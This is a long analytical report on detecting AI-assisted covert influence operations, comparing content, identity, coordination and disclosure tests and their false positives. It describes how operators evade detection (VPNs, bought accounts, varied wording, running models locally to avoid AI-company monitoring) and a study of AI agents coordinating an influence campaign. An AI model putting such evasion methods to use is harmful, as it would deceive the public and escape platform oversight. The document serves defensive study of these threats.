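Location blocks stopped none of the five operations that OpenAI reported between June and October 2026. The operations came from China, Russia and Iran, and the operators used VPNs in every case. Location blocks probably deter an unknown number of casual users, but professional influence operators can be expected to have VPNs.

Operators can return after their accounts are banned. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes how the company banned five accounts connected with two Iranian operations that it had disrupted the year before. Operators can also move to a competitor. The persona service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

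On social media, operators can buy accounts instead of opening their own. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell later as older accounts. Verifying that many accounts with American phone numbers would cost about $150,000 at the average price the Cambridge index recorded, and about $2.8 million with Japanese numbers. A network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, got some of its profiles from account farms. A Russian network used other people's accounts. No Bell posted on a page called "Kenya Watchtower", which was originally called "Farmtown5".

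The largest published example at an AI company concerns alleged distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, rather than persuasion. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose. It said the accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 each. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request data and shared infrastructure. It then tightened verification for student accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes people abused most often.

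An influence operation needs far fewer accounts than that. The 12 networks in Meta's latest report had fewer than a tenth as many combined. These figures date from before Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, so they show how weak ordinary registration was but little about document checks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many false, stolen or borrowed documents get through those checks. The use of local staff in Latin America suggests that a well-funded operation could often pass them by finding a real person with a real passport.

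### Experiments on evasion

Operators who were never caught do not appear in enforcement reports, so researchers create their own campaigns to measure what detectors miss. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added channels written by a language model, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign. The added channels spread invented claims, so the experiment produced no disinformation about real people.

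Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried 20 combinations of wording, timing, links and language in campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels. They tried some combinations in a calm fortnight and others during the war between Israel and Iran, when there was far more traffic to hide in. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign varied those features. A detector that compares meaning did better. It uses a model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. It found campaigns that posted heavily, including those that mixed English and Russian, but missed those that posted little. Campaign posts made up 29 percent of a channel's output at four a day and 9 percent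 at one a day.

The researchers also used a language model to simulate a whole network of Telegram channels, and every detector failed on it. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so a campaign didn't stand out. They treat this as a flaw in the simulation, but real platforms could come to resemble it if ordinary users let AI write more of their posts.

Content tests get some hope from a simple classifier that, when shown one simulated and one real post from the same channels, picked out the simulated one 96 percent of the time. Part of that accuracy came from the real posts responding to later events, since the classifier could also tell old real posts from new ones 66 percent of the time. The rest suggests that the model that wrote the simulated posts had a recognisable style. But one model wrote all of them, and plenty of honest channels use AI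 too.

Developers trained older bot detectors on accounts that ran simple scripts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that these detectors lost accuracy in an experiment called BotSim, when researchers tested them on a simulated network of AI-run accounts. This does not contradict Meta's claim that behavioural detection still works, because BotSim tested judgements about single accounts, whereas Meta's investigators can compare many accounts and see who logs in to them.

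AI agents may also coordinate without anyone directing them in detail. In 2025 Orlando, Luceri and colleagues simulated an influence operation with AI agents on a social network. Some agents knew only their common goal, others also knew which accounts were on their side, and a third group discussed and voted on a strategy. Knowing their teammates made the agents coordinate almost as closely as voting did. This could make a human organiser harder to find, because the accounts would not need constant instructions. But the agents still left the traces that software uses to detect coordination. As they became more organised, their network grew denser, their messages grew more alike and their amplification of one another grew more synchronised.

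### What each signal costs to fake

The cases and experiments suggest very different prices for the signals that tests rely on:

| Signal | What operators did | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Had AI write or reword it | Almost nothing; one prompt produced seven tweets |
| Location | Used VPNs or proxies | A small subscription |
| Ordinary account | Bought, stole or repurposed one | From $0.10 for a phone check, more for an older account |
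| Real, named person | Hired freelancers or unwitting staff | Wages, and the risk that somebody talks |
| Independent behaviour | Posted less, or less in step | Lost reach |
| Reputation | Built a false institution or persuaded editors | Months of work |
| Records of who pays and gives orders | Kept them out of investigators' sight | Losing outside tools and contractors |

Changing the wording is by far the cheapest way to hide an operation. A fake location or an ordinary account also costs very little for anyone with a budget. One of the Rybar proposals that OpenAI found gave a cost of up to $600,000 a year for its most ambitious project.

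Operators who pretend to be uncoordinated have to post less or run more channels. In the TeleTwin experiment, a quiet campaign with ten channels published 10 campaign posts a day instead of 40, and would need 40 channels to match that volume. A slower, smaller operation may be harder to find, but it has a smaller effect. The Japanese campaign had little reach even though its operators weren't careful.

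Reputation is the slowest part of a fake identity to build, which may be why operators now try to borrow it from real news outlets. An invented journalist can get published if just one editor fails to check who they are. Software that detects coordinated accounts misses this tactic entirely, because the operation consists of one byline on articles that a real outlet chose to publish.

Records of payments and orders are the hardest to fake because managers need accurate ones to run the campaign. Operators can only hide such records, for instance by running their own AI models, as the Chinese operators did. But both they and the people behind Data Center Bandwagon gave themselves away by using ChatGPT to tidy up the paperwork. More disciplined operators would be much harder to catch this way.

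### How the totals have moved

OpenAI and Meta still publish reports on the operations they find. OpenAI has moved from long reports covering scams, hacking and influence operations together to shorter ones on one or two influence operations at a time. Nine of the 30 covert operations drawn from its reports are in the four 2026 reports in the table. Anthropic was also still disclosing cases in November 2026.

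Meta's threat reports had already become less frequent before they moved to a half-yearly schedule in March 2026. The number of new networks they cover has fluctuated, with three in the *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Meta, 2025), from Benin, Ghana and China, and twelve in the August 2026 report. One Iranian network in the March 2026 report had 367 Facebook accounts and 360 Instagram accounts (Novruz, 2026, *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*).

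Meta seems to have disclosed operations less often after August 2021. François and douek counted 157 by the end of that month, and an unofficial tally, the *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard*, lists 214 from April 2018 to the end of 2025. That leaves about 57 for the last four years and four months, or roughly 13 a year, compared with about 46 a year before. The two counts may use different definitions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. There may have been fewer operations, operators may have hidden better or moved elsewhere, or Meta may have looked less hard or published less.

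Google's quarterly bulletins instead count removals, most of them of YouTube channels. They reported more than 23,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 11,000 in the second, with a large share linked to China. These figures mostly reflect how many spam channels a few persistent campaigns opened, so the drop does not mean there were half as many operations. TikTok's method is closer to Meta's because it reports networks individually, as it did for the Philippine midterms.

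Many of the posts in OpenAI's cases appeared on X, which seems to have stopped releasing data on influence operations after Elon Musk bought it, then called Twitter, in 2022. X still removes accounts, including those in the Tech and Tariffs case, but outsiders know why those were removed only because OpenAI was investigating the same people.

### Operations that never reach a report

These reports cover only operations that somebody caught and a company then decided to publish, so the operations in them are probably not typical.

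Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful operations are under way, and investigators catch half of the careless ones and 5 percent of the careful ones. Their reports would cover 55 operations, of which 50, or 91 percent, were careless. A reader might conclude that operators upload their own plans, make elementary mistakes in English and reach hardly anyone, even though half of all operations were careful and investigators missed 145 of the 200.

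The same filter distorts comparisons between tests. If a company looks mainly for suspicious behaviour, behaviour will appear to be the best way to find operations. An AI company that studies prompts will find operators who reveal themselves in prompts. OpenAI cannot learn from its own logs about an operation that uses only Chinese models, and the February report suggests that the largest operation it described relied heavily on those models.

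Companies also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. OpenAI's June report covered campaigns against data centres and OpenAI itself. Hardly anyone saw these campaigns, but OpenAI said they mattered because of what they revealed about Chinese operators' intentions. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in data centres. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but it might not have thought a campaign in favour of data centres worth reporting if it had reached equally few people.

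Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. In principle, two companies' lists could give a similar estimate of hidden operations. Suppose that Meta finds 40 operations and OpenAI finds 30, with 10 on both lists. Meta has then found a third of OpenAI's operations. If the two companies search independently, it has probably found about a third of all operations, which would make the total

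40 × 30 / 10 = 120

But the companies do not search independently. Meta found the Burke Institute's accounts because of OpenAI, and OpenAI found No Bell because of Meta. In 2025 Meta also began investigating an Iranian network after a tip from Google, according to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). If five of the ten shared operations were on Meta's list only because of OpenAI's tips, Meta would have found 35 by itself, and the estimate would rise to 35 × 30 / 5, or 210. Tips help enforcement, but they make the lists look more complete than they are. Careful operators also make the estimate too low, because those who hide well from one company probably hide well from the other. To correct for the tips, outsiders would need to know how each investigation began, which the companies only sometimes disclose.

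## Whom each test wrongly catches

Companies' reports on influence operations rarely mention honest users they mistook for operators. The public learns about these users mostly from researchers' experiments, appeal records and a few embarrassing cases. Some studies give the false-positive rate, while others give the share of flagged cases that turn out to be innocent, which also depends on the base rate.

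### Writers who sound like machines

An official who receives thousands of similar emails might run them through software meant to recognise AI-written text. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tried seven such detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign learners. The detectors wrongly classed more than half of these as AI-generated, but correctly classed almost all the essays by American eighth-graders.

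*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, links the errors to *perplexity*, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words, and so do language models. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the students' word choice, the detectors flagged far fewer of their essays, so a student could use AI to avoid suspicion. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

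People often quote this study's figure of nearly 98 percent, which is the share of TOEFL essays that at least one of the seven detectors flagged. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) presents it as one detector's result, which makes that detector look far worse than it was. The same review reports that detectors also have trouble with formulaic human writing, such as literature reviews. Form letters to officials are also formulaic, so detectors may misjudge them too.

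According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, said it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. That does not help people who write social media comments, which are nearly always shorter. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. Writers who are wrongly flagged have nothing specific to rebut, because an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied passage.

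Comparing groups of writers leaves open whether their language or their subject caused the errors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, instead compared two versions of the same document. They took 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, along with the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing firm where Jeong works. To measure false positives, the researchers used manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which people had almost certainly written themselves, and 13 detectors with their default settings:

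| Detector | Manuscripts wrongly flagged before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, Log-likelihood, Entropy, GLTR | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR, DiVeye, BiScope, Binoculars | 0–0.6% | 0.1–0.6% |

Professional editing made a manuscript less likely to trigger MAGE but more likely to trigger Fast-DetectGPT, so a writer who doesn't know which detector a reader uses can't know whether editing will help. The four best detectors made hardly any mistakes, but a detector that never flagged anything would have made even fewer, so these figures don't show how much AI-written text each one would catch.

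### Advertisements mistaken for politics

Facebook looks for political advertisements that buyers have not declared, and it misjudged most of the undeclared advertisements in the audit by Le Pochat and colleagues. Using Facebook's definition of a political advertisement, three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 American advertisements that Facebook had taken down as undeclared political ones. They judged 166 not political and 65 political, and could not agree on the other 69. The 55 percent error rate counts only the 166 as errors, out of all 300. Among the 231 they agreed on, Facebook was wrong about 72 percent.

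Of the 166, 73 promoted ordinary products or services and 42 concerned COVID-19 or other health topics. *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*, published by Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre at New York University, includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's invitation to look at its new models. Only six cases seemed to result from crude keyword matching, such as an advertisement for a shop called Mayors. If the American error rate applied everywhere, Facebook wrongly took down about 67,000 advertisements in the seven months of the study. It reversed 1,413 takedowns, or about one for every 48 estimated mistakes.

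Facebook also found only 22 percent of the undeclared political advertisements and missed 116,963. According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, it missed up to 45 percent of advertisements from obviously political pages in Malaysia, but under 1 percent in the United States. These misses hurt honest campaigners too. When Facebook banned political advertising for several months after the 2020 American election, 1,018 advertisers that had previously run only political advertisements ran 71,426 undeclared ones, while rivals who obeyed the ban could not advertise.

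An earlier experiment, reported in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias and colleagues, 2021), measured the false-positive rate directly. In autumn 2018, six people tried to place 238 advertisements that Facebook's rules allowed, on subjects such as Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook blocked 10 of them, or 4.2 percent. This is compatible with the 55 percent error rate because undeclared political advertisements are rare. The rate for ordinary advertisements is probably even lower, since the researchers chose subjects that a reviewer might mistake for politics. Google blocked nothing in the same study, but the researchers could not tell whether it was more accurate or was not enforcing its rule.

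### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and in January 2025 it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* explains that this estimate left out its response to large spam attacks. Meta announced that it would stop searching proactively for less severe violations and rely more on user reports. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the reduction at more than 75 percent on a weekly basis. But a company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if its judgement is no better.

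Precision is a fairer measure. Meta first published worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2025, when precision was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a software bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

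Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having reviewers recheck samples of removed content against its policies, so removing an innocent post counts as correct if a badly written rule prohibits it. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 percent of 100 billion is 100 million. These figures don't include separate error rates for coordinated inauthentic behaviour or account bans, which matter most to a wrongly accused campaigner.

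### People whom identity checks shut out

An identity check rejects everyone who lacks the right document, including honest users. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many genuine users fail or abandon their document checks.

Facebook's experience shows that a document does not always settle whether a name is genuine. Its rules required people to use the name they go by in real life, and it asked for identification when someone reported a name as fake. In September 2014 it locked out many drag performers, mostly around San Francisco, after one person reported several hundred accounts. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, apologised and said that the rule had never required legal names. He also wrote that 99 percent of the several hundred thousand reports of fake names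 each week concerned people doing harm. If he was right, 300,000 weekly reports would still include 3,000 about people who had done nothing wrong.

Native Americans had similar trouble. Facebook locked out Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer, in early 2015 because it doubted her surname. Another Lakota user, Lance Browneyes, sent in proof of his name, and Facebook changed it to Lance Brown. It restored his real name after he threatened to sue. In December 2015 Facebook began letting users explain special circumstances and began asking people who reported a name to give more detail. Both groups had names that looked invented to a stranger, and anyone who disliked them could trigger a check by reporting them.

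X tried a milder identity test in November 2025, when it started showing where accounts are based without blocking anyone. Some results were useful. An account called @American turned out to be based in Pakistan. Darren Linvill of Clemson University had long suspected that some supposedly British accounts belonged to the Iranian government. He found one that had connected through an Iranian version of the app, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025).

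The labels also made honest people look like impostors. The Israeli government condemned "fake 'Gazan' accounts", apparently including that of a man whose label connected him to Britain. He posted a video of himself among tents and said he had left Gaza only once, to study in London. X placed three NBC journalists in countries they had recently visited. It also suspended a fan account for Ivanka Trump that turned out to be based in Nigeria, although the profile denied any connection with her and X's rules allow fan accounts.

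Social Media Today reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed some of the errors on an older method of estimating location. *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA...* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that he then promised 99.99 percent accuracy after an update, a figure outsiders could not check. At that rate X would still mislabel 10,000 of every 100 million accounts. Some users also faked screenshots to accuse Americans of posting from abroad.

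A correct label can do harm too. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warned that the feature could expose journalists and activists who had fled their countries. Users could show a wider region instead of their country but apparently could not hide their location. Operators can avoid the label with a VPN, as they avoid AI companies' location blocks. X warns that the location shown for some VPN users may be inaccurate, but an exile using a VPN to hide from a hostile government can get the same warning.

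### Parliaments that look like influence operations

Most tests of coordination software compare influence operations with random users, who have little reason to act together. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, made the comparison harder by including groups that coordinate openly. Their data, more than 160 million tweets, covered ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states, active in 2018 and 2019, and four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and users chosen by a random walk through follower lists.

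The researchers drew six networks per day for each campaign or community. One connected accounts that retweeted each other. The other five connected accounts that, within one minute of each other, posted the same text, retweeted the same accounts, or used the same hashtag, mention or link. They described each network with seven numbers, such as its number of accounts and the average number of connections per account. This gave 42 numbers per day, which they also combined by week. They trained a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees (100 in this case), on the previous 60 days of activity and then used it to classify new activity.

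In the easier version, the classifier judged new activity from campaigns and communities that it had already seen. In the harder version, it had to judge a campaign or community that had played no part in its training, as a platform must do when a new operation appears. The researchers also varied the mix. One set-up had 5 campaigns and 15 samples of legitimate communities, and the other had 2 and 18. With activity combined by week, the results were:

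| What the classifier judged | Campaigns to legitimate samples | Precision | Campaign activity detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups it had trained on | 5 to 15 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Groups it had trained on | 2 to 18 | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| New groups | 5 to 15 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New groups | 2 to 18 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

On new groups, about three in five of the classifier's flags were correct when legitimate samples outnumbered campaigns by three to one. At nine to one, just over a quarter were correct. Judging single days instead of weeks raised those shares to 64 and 45 percent respectively, which is still poor.

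Calculations from the table indicate that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 20 to 30 percent of the new legitimate activity in both set-ups. This suggests that precision fell mainly because there were more legitimate groups to misjudge, although the second set-up also gave the classifier fewer campaigns to learn from. Campaigns would be a much smaller share of the groups on a real platform. If one community in 1,000 were a campaign, fewer than one flag in 200 would be right at that error rate.

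The researchers examined the ten days on which the classifier most consistently mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. On three of them, a real event had prompted many people to post at once. Members of Congress were responding to the State of the Union address in February 2019 and to President Trump's declaration of a national emergency that month, and British politicians were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had no obvious event. On those days the communities showed little coordination, but it was of several kinds at once, whereas the classifier had learned to associate legitimate groups with retweeting.

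Most errors fell on days outside those ten, so events explain only some of the false alarms. Politicians are unusually well coordinated and have staff who post for them, so the results may overstate the risk for a sports club. The results are a good guide for unions, parties and protest movements, which also respond together to the news. Vargas and colleagues concluded that their method could give a human analyst evidence but was not ready to run on its own, because forcing a yes-or-no answer could lead a platform to suspend genuine users.

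### A protest that genuine activists had joined

Human investigators can also harm honest groups even when they correctly identify fake accounts. On 31 July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. One of the pages, "Resisters", had created an event for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally planned for August. Its fake administrators had persuaded five genuine pages to co-host the event, and more than 600 people had said they would attend. Facebook deleted the event too.

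Local activists objected that the protest was theirs. They had been organising against the rally, and when Facebook deleted the event less than two weeks beforehand, they lost their list of supporters. The deletion also implied that foreigners were behind their work. The protest still went ahead and drew thousands of people. Facebook could reply that leaving the event up would have let a covert operator keep its audience. But it might have done less damage by handing the event to the five genuine pages and telling everyone who had signed up what had happened.

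Meta changed its rules to address this problem in late 2025, announcing that it wanted genuine communities, pages and groups to stay on its services if a covert operation had targeted them or taken them over without their involvement. It has not published how many genuine groups earlier takedowns removed, and outside researchers can rarely work this out. For example, in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, the labels for accounts in the 2019 British election mark only coordination, because the data cannot establish whether the accounts were genuine.

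### Real photographs with an AI label

Disclosure rules are more likely to catch the wrong people when a platform adds the labels than when senders label their own content. In 2024 Meta put a "Made with AI" label on images whose hidden data indicated the use of AI tools. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July and later moved the notice to a menu for images that AI had edited but not generated.

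Such a label leaves the picture up but may make people trust the photographer less. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, an AI label made people trust a headline less even when a human had written it. A platform that used software to decide which accounts are "automated" would also mislabel some genuine accounts. At the 2.2 percent false-positive rate of the best bot classifier in the 2026 test, it would mislabel 2.2 million of every 100 million. Neither Meta nor X appears to have published a false-positive rate for its labels.

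### What people can do about a mistake

The tests differ in what an innocent person would have to prove:

| Test | Who is wrongly caught | Usual cost | What would settle an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Second-language writers, shops, health advertisers | A post or advertisement; sometimes an accusation | The text, which another reviewer can read |
| Identity | People without documents, performers, travellers, exiles | An account, or a misleading public label | A document, which may be the thing they lack |
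| Coordination | Activists, parties, genuine groups that fakes have joined | An account, page or event | Login and network records that only the company has |
| Disclosure | Photographers, people who write like machines | Credibility | Proof that no machine or sponsor was involved |

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to appeal a platform's decision to the platform and then to an independent body. Since the law took effect, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms reversed their decisions in 39 percent of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The rate was 46 percent at TikTok and just under 10 percent at YouTube. Google Search received 17.8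 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

These rates are not error rates, because people who think they have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. TikTok's automated decisions proved correct 97.6 percent of the time in later checks, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights, and that is compatible with a reversal rate of 46 percent. If TikTok removes a million posts at that accuracy, 24,000 removals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly affected appeal, and 14,000 of the others do too, TikTok will reverse 12,000 of 26,000 decisions, or 46 percent. Reviewers who rarely change their minds can also produce a low reversal rate, so a high one may mean that the appeal system works.

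Independent bodies side with users even more often. Maynard counts 7,770 decisions in the same half-year, of which 85.5 percent went against the platform. Much of this probably reflects platforms' failure to defend themselves. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the platform did not supply the disputed content and the centre ruled for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. That figure includes posts that users wanted removed, and for posts that platforms had taken down, it was 52 percent.

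This system works worst for account suspensions. The centre received more than 14,000 requests to review them, of which over 5,000 qualified, but platforms supplied enough material for it to review fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, which suits content tests but would reveal little about a ban for coordination. It also doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, so a performer whom a platform mistakes for an impostor has to go elsewhere. Its decisions are not binding and took 65 days on average, too long to help a campaigner whose account is suspended a month before an election.

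Appeals within the platform also have limits. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain their case and provide evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the law. The act also lets platforms suspend people who keep filing baseless complaints. YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025, but Maynard's data do not show how many of those complaints had merit.

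### Bans at AI companies

AI companies disclose less about wrongful bans than the large social platforms do. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or nearly 11 percent of appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. Anthropic does not explain the increase in bans, publish a false-positive rate or separate influence operations from other violations. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, or about 4 percent, according to its *Platform Security* (2025).

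The 42,000 reversals are roughly the minimum number of mistaken bans. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. That estimate is probably too high, because people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic's reviewers may also have rejected some valid appeals. Bans for signing up from an unsupported location could also catch an honest customer who was traveling or using a VPN. Appeals Centre Europe handles only social media platforms, so a banned Claude user cannot turn to it.

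OpenAI's reports on influence operations describe the accounts it banned but give no error rate. Outside readers can check the posts and websites the reports name, but not the accounts' records. Either company could estimate its error rate as Meta does, by having reviewers recheck a random sample of bans, and could publish a separate rate for each rule.

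## Using the tests together

If a company acts only when several tests agree, it will punish fewer second-language writers and exiles than if it relies on any one of them. Investigators of influence operations usually give a different reason for combining tests, which is that each kind of evidence is incomplete. François took this view, and OpenAI drew a similar lesson in February 2026 from the uneven reach of posts such as Fish Food's tweets. It recommended studying who the operators are and how they behave "as well as the content they generate". A year earlier, OpenAI had written that "no one entity has a monopoly on detection".

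The tweets suggest why some posts spread, but they don't show that a company makes better decisions with three tests than with one. Direct evidence on this is thin and mixed. In the test on 730 accounts, a bot classifier that combined content and behaviour made somewhat fewer mistakes than one that used behaviour alone. But Iannucci and colleagues gained little by combining traces of coordination.

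One test is sometimes enough. A request for 50 comments from 50 invented voters justifies a refusal no matter who makes it, and a wrong refusal does the user little harm. Companies have much more reason to combine tests before closing an account or removing a network, because a mistake then does more harm and the evidence is usually less clear.

### Who can observe what

No organisation can run all the tests well, because each has access to different records:

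| Organisation | What it can observe | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, uploaded files, login locations | Whether anyone published the text, and who read it |
| Social media platform | Accounts, timing, devices, spread | Prompts, and orders or payments made elsewhere |
| Email provider or phone carrier | Sending domain or number, volume, complaints | Who commissioned the message |
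| Regulator | Registrations, filings, records it can demand | Anything nobody has filed, until it investigates |
| Developer of a downloadable model | Downloads | Prompts and outputs |

An AI company can sometimes connect activities that look unrelated to everyone else. In a case OpenAI reported in February 2025, users who were probably in China generated English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident and former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School, which accounts posing as Indians and Americans posted on X. The same users generated long Spanish articles criticising the United States, which news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published. X could see the comments and an editor in Peru could see an article, but neither could know that the same people had produced both. OpenAI said that the comments alone might have led it to blame the Spamouflage campaign.

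But an AI company often can't see what happens to a text after its model writes it. Another group in the same report generated comments about Chinese dissident organisations, but OpenAI never found the comments online. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI saw requests for promotional posts but did not see how the institute's articles were written, because OpenAI's models did not write them. Online traces suggested that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences or submitted articles on its behalf, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Payment records or interviews might show the connection, but a regulator or the police would have to obtain them.

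Nobody monitors a model that runs on the operator's own computer. One user in the February 2025 report asked ChatGPT to correct code for a tool that monitored social media for Chinese clients. The code mostly referred to a small Llama model from Meta, used with Ollama, a program for running models locally. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had ever used the code. Meta would not have known either, because a downloaded model does not send its prompts to the developer. An operator who does all their writing this way can avoid monitoring by AI companies, and the first outsider able to notice may be a platform or a newspaper editor.

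### What companies share

Companies share leads privately and publish reports that others can follow up. A lead from Meta started OpenAI's No Bell investigation. After OpenAI shared what it knew about a romance scam, Meta traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. In a case possibly connected with North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses that hosted unknown files. It removed details that could identify the users and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security firms now reliably detect the files.

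Governments receive some of this information too. OpenAI gave the relevant authorities information about both of its October 2026 cases, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", wording that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

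Privacy limits the sharing of identity data most, because a passport record reveals far more about a person than a malicious web address does. Anthropic keeps verification data between itself and Persona unless legal process requires otherwise, so someone it bans after checking their passport could show the same passport to a competitor. Companies could prevent this by exchanging scrambled document numbers, but then one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of all of their services.

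A shared lead also isn't independent confirmation. Suppose Meta suspects a network and tells OpenAI, which bans some related accounts and tells X. If X counts the two companies' suspicions as separate evidence, it may be counting Meta's judgement twice. Companies can avoid this by sharing the evidence behind a suspicion, so the recipient can form its own opinion.

### An order for the tests

The tests burden honest people to different degrees, which suggests an order for using them. Process signals are a good place to start because software can look for coordination without asking users for anything. Identity checks ask more of people, so they should be required only for flagged accounts. Investigators can then use posts, requests and uploaded files as evidence of what the accounts were for, and a person can decide whether to remove the accounts.

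On the imaginary platform with a million accounts, this would mean asking 10,890 users for identification instead of everyone. About 99 percent of honest users would never be asked.

Reddit's published practice resembles the first two stages. In March 2026 it announced checks for accounts that show signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast. Its rules don't prohibit AI-written posts, although each forum's volunteer moderators can, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. The checks will be rare, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Permitted bots get an "[APP]" label, so the scheme also includes some disclosure.

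Reddit wants to know whether there is a person behind an account, not who that person is. Biometric Update reports that Reddit prefers passkeys, which require someone to perform an action on a device, such as unlocking it, and would ask for government documents only as a last resort. This protects anonymous users, but one person could probably approve passkeys for 30 accounts, as the Zurich researchers could have done for their bots. A personhood credential that allows only one account per person would be stricter, and Reddit is considering World's.

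Anthropic covers more of the stages, though not necessarily in this order, with its classifiers, its threat intelligence team and its document checks on some flagged accounts. OpenAI's reports show how content can serve as evidence, since they describe what the operators requested, who they probably were and how they worked. No AI company or platform seems to have published a procedure that includes all four stages.

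Data Center Bandwagon illustrates how the stages might work together at an AI company. The operators' use of Simplified Chinese and VPNs would not have been enough to raise suspicion, because many honest emigrants and travellers use both. Combined with the operators' request for code to automate logins, it would have been a reason to look more closely. Asking for identity documents might have made them abandon the accounts or borrow somebody's passport. The work reports they uploaded would have been enough for an investigator to ban them with some confidence.

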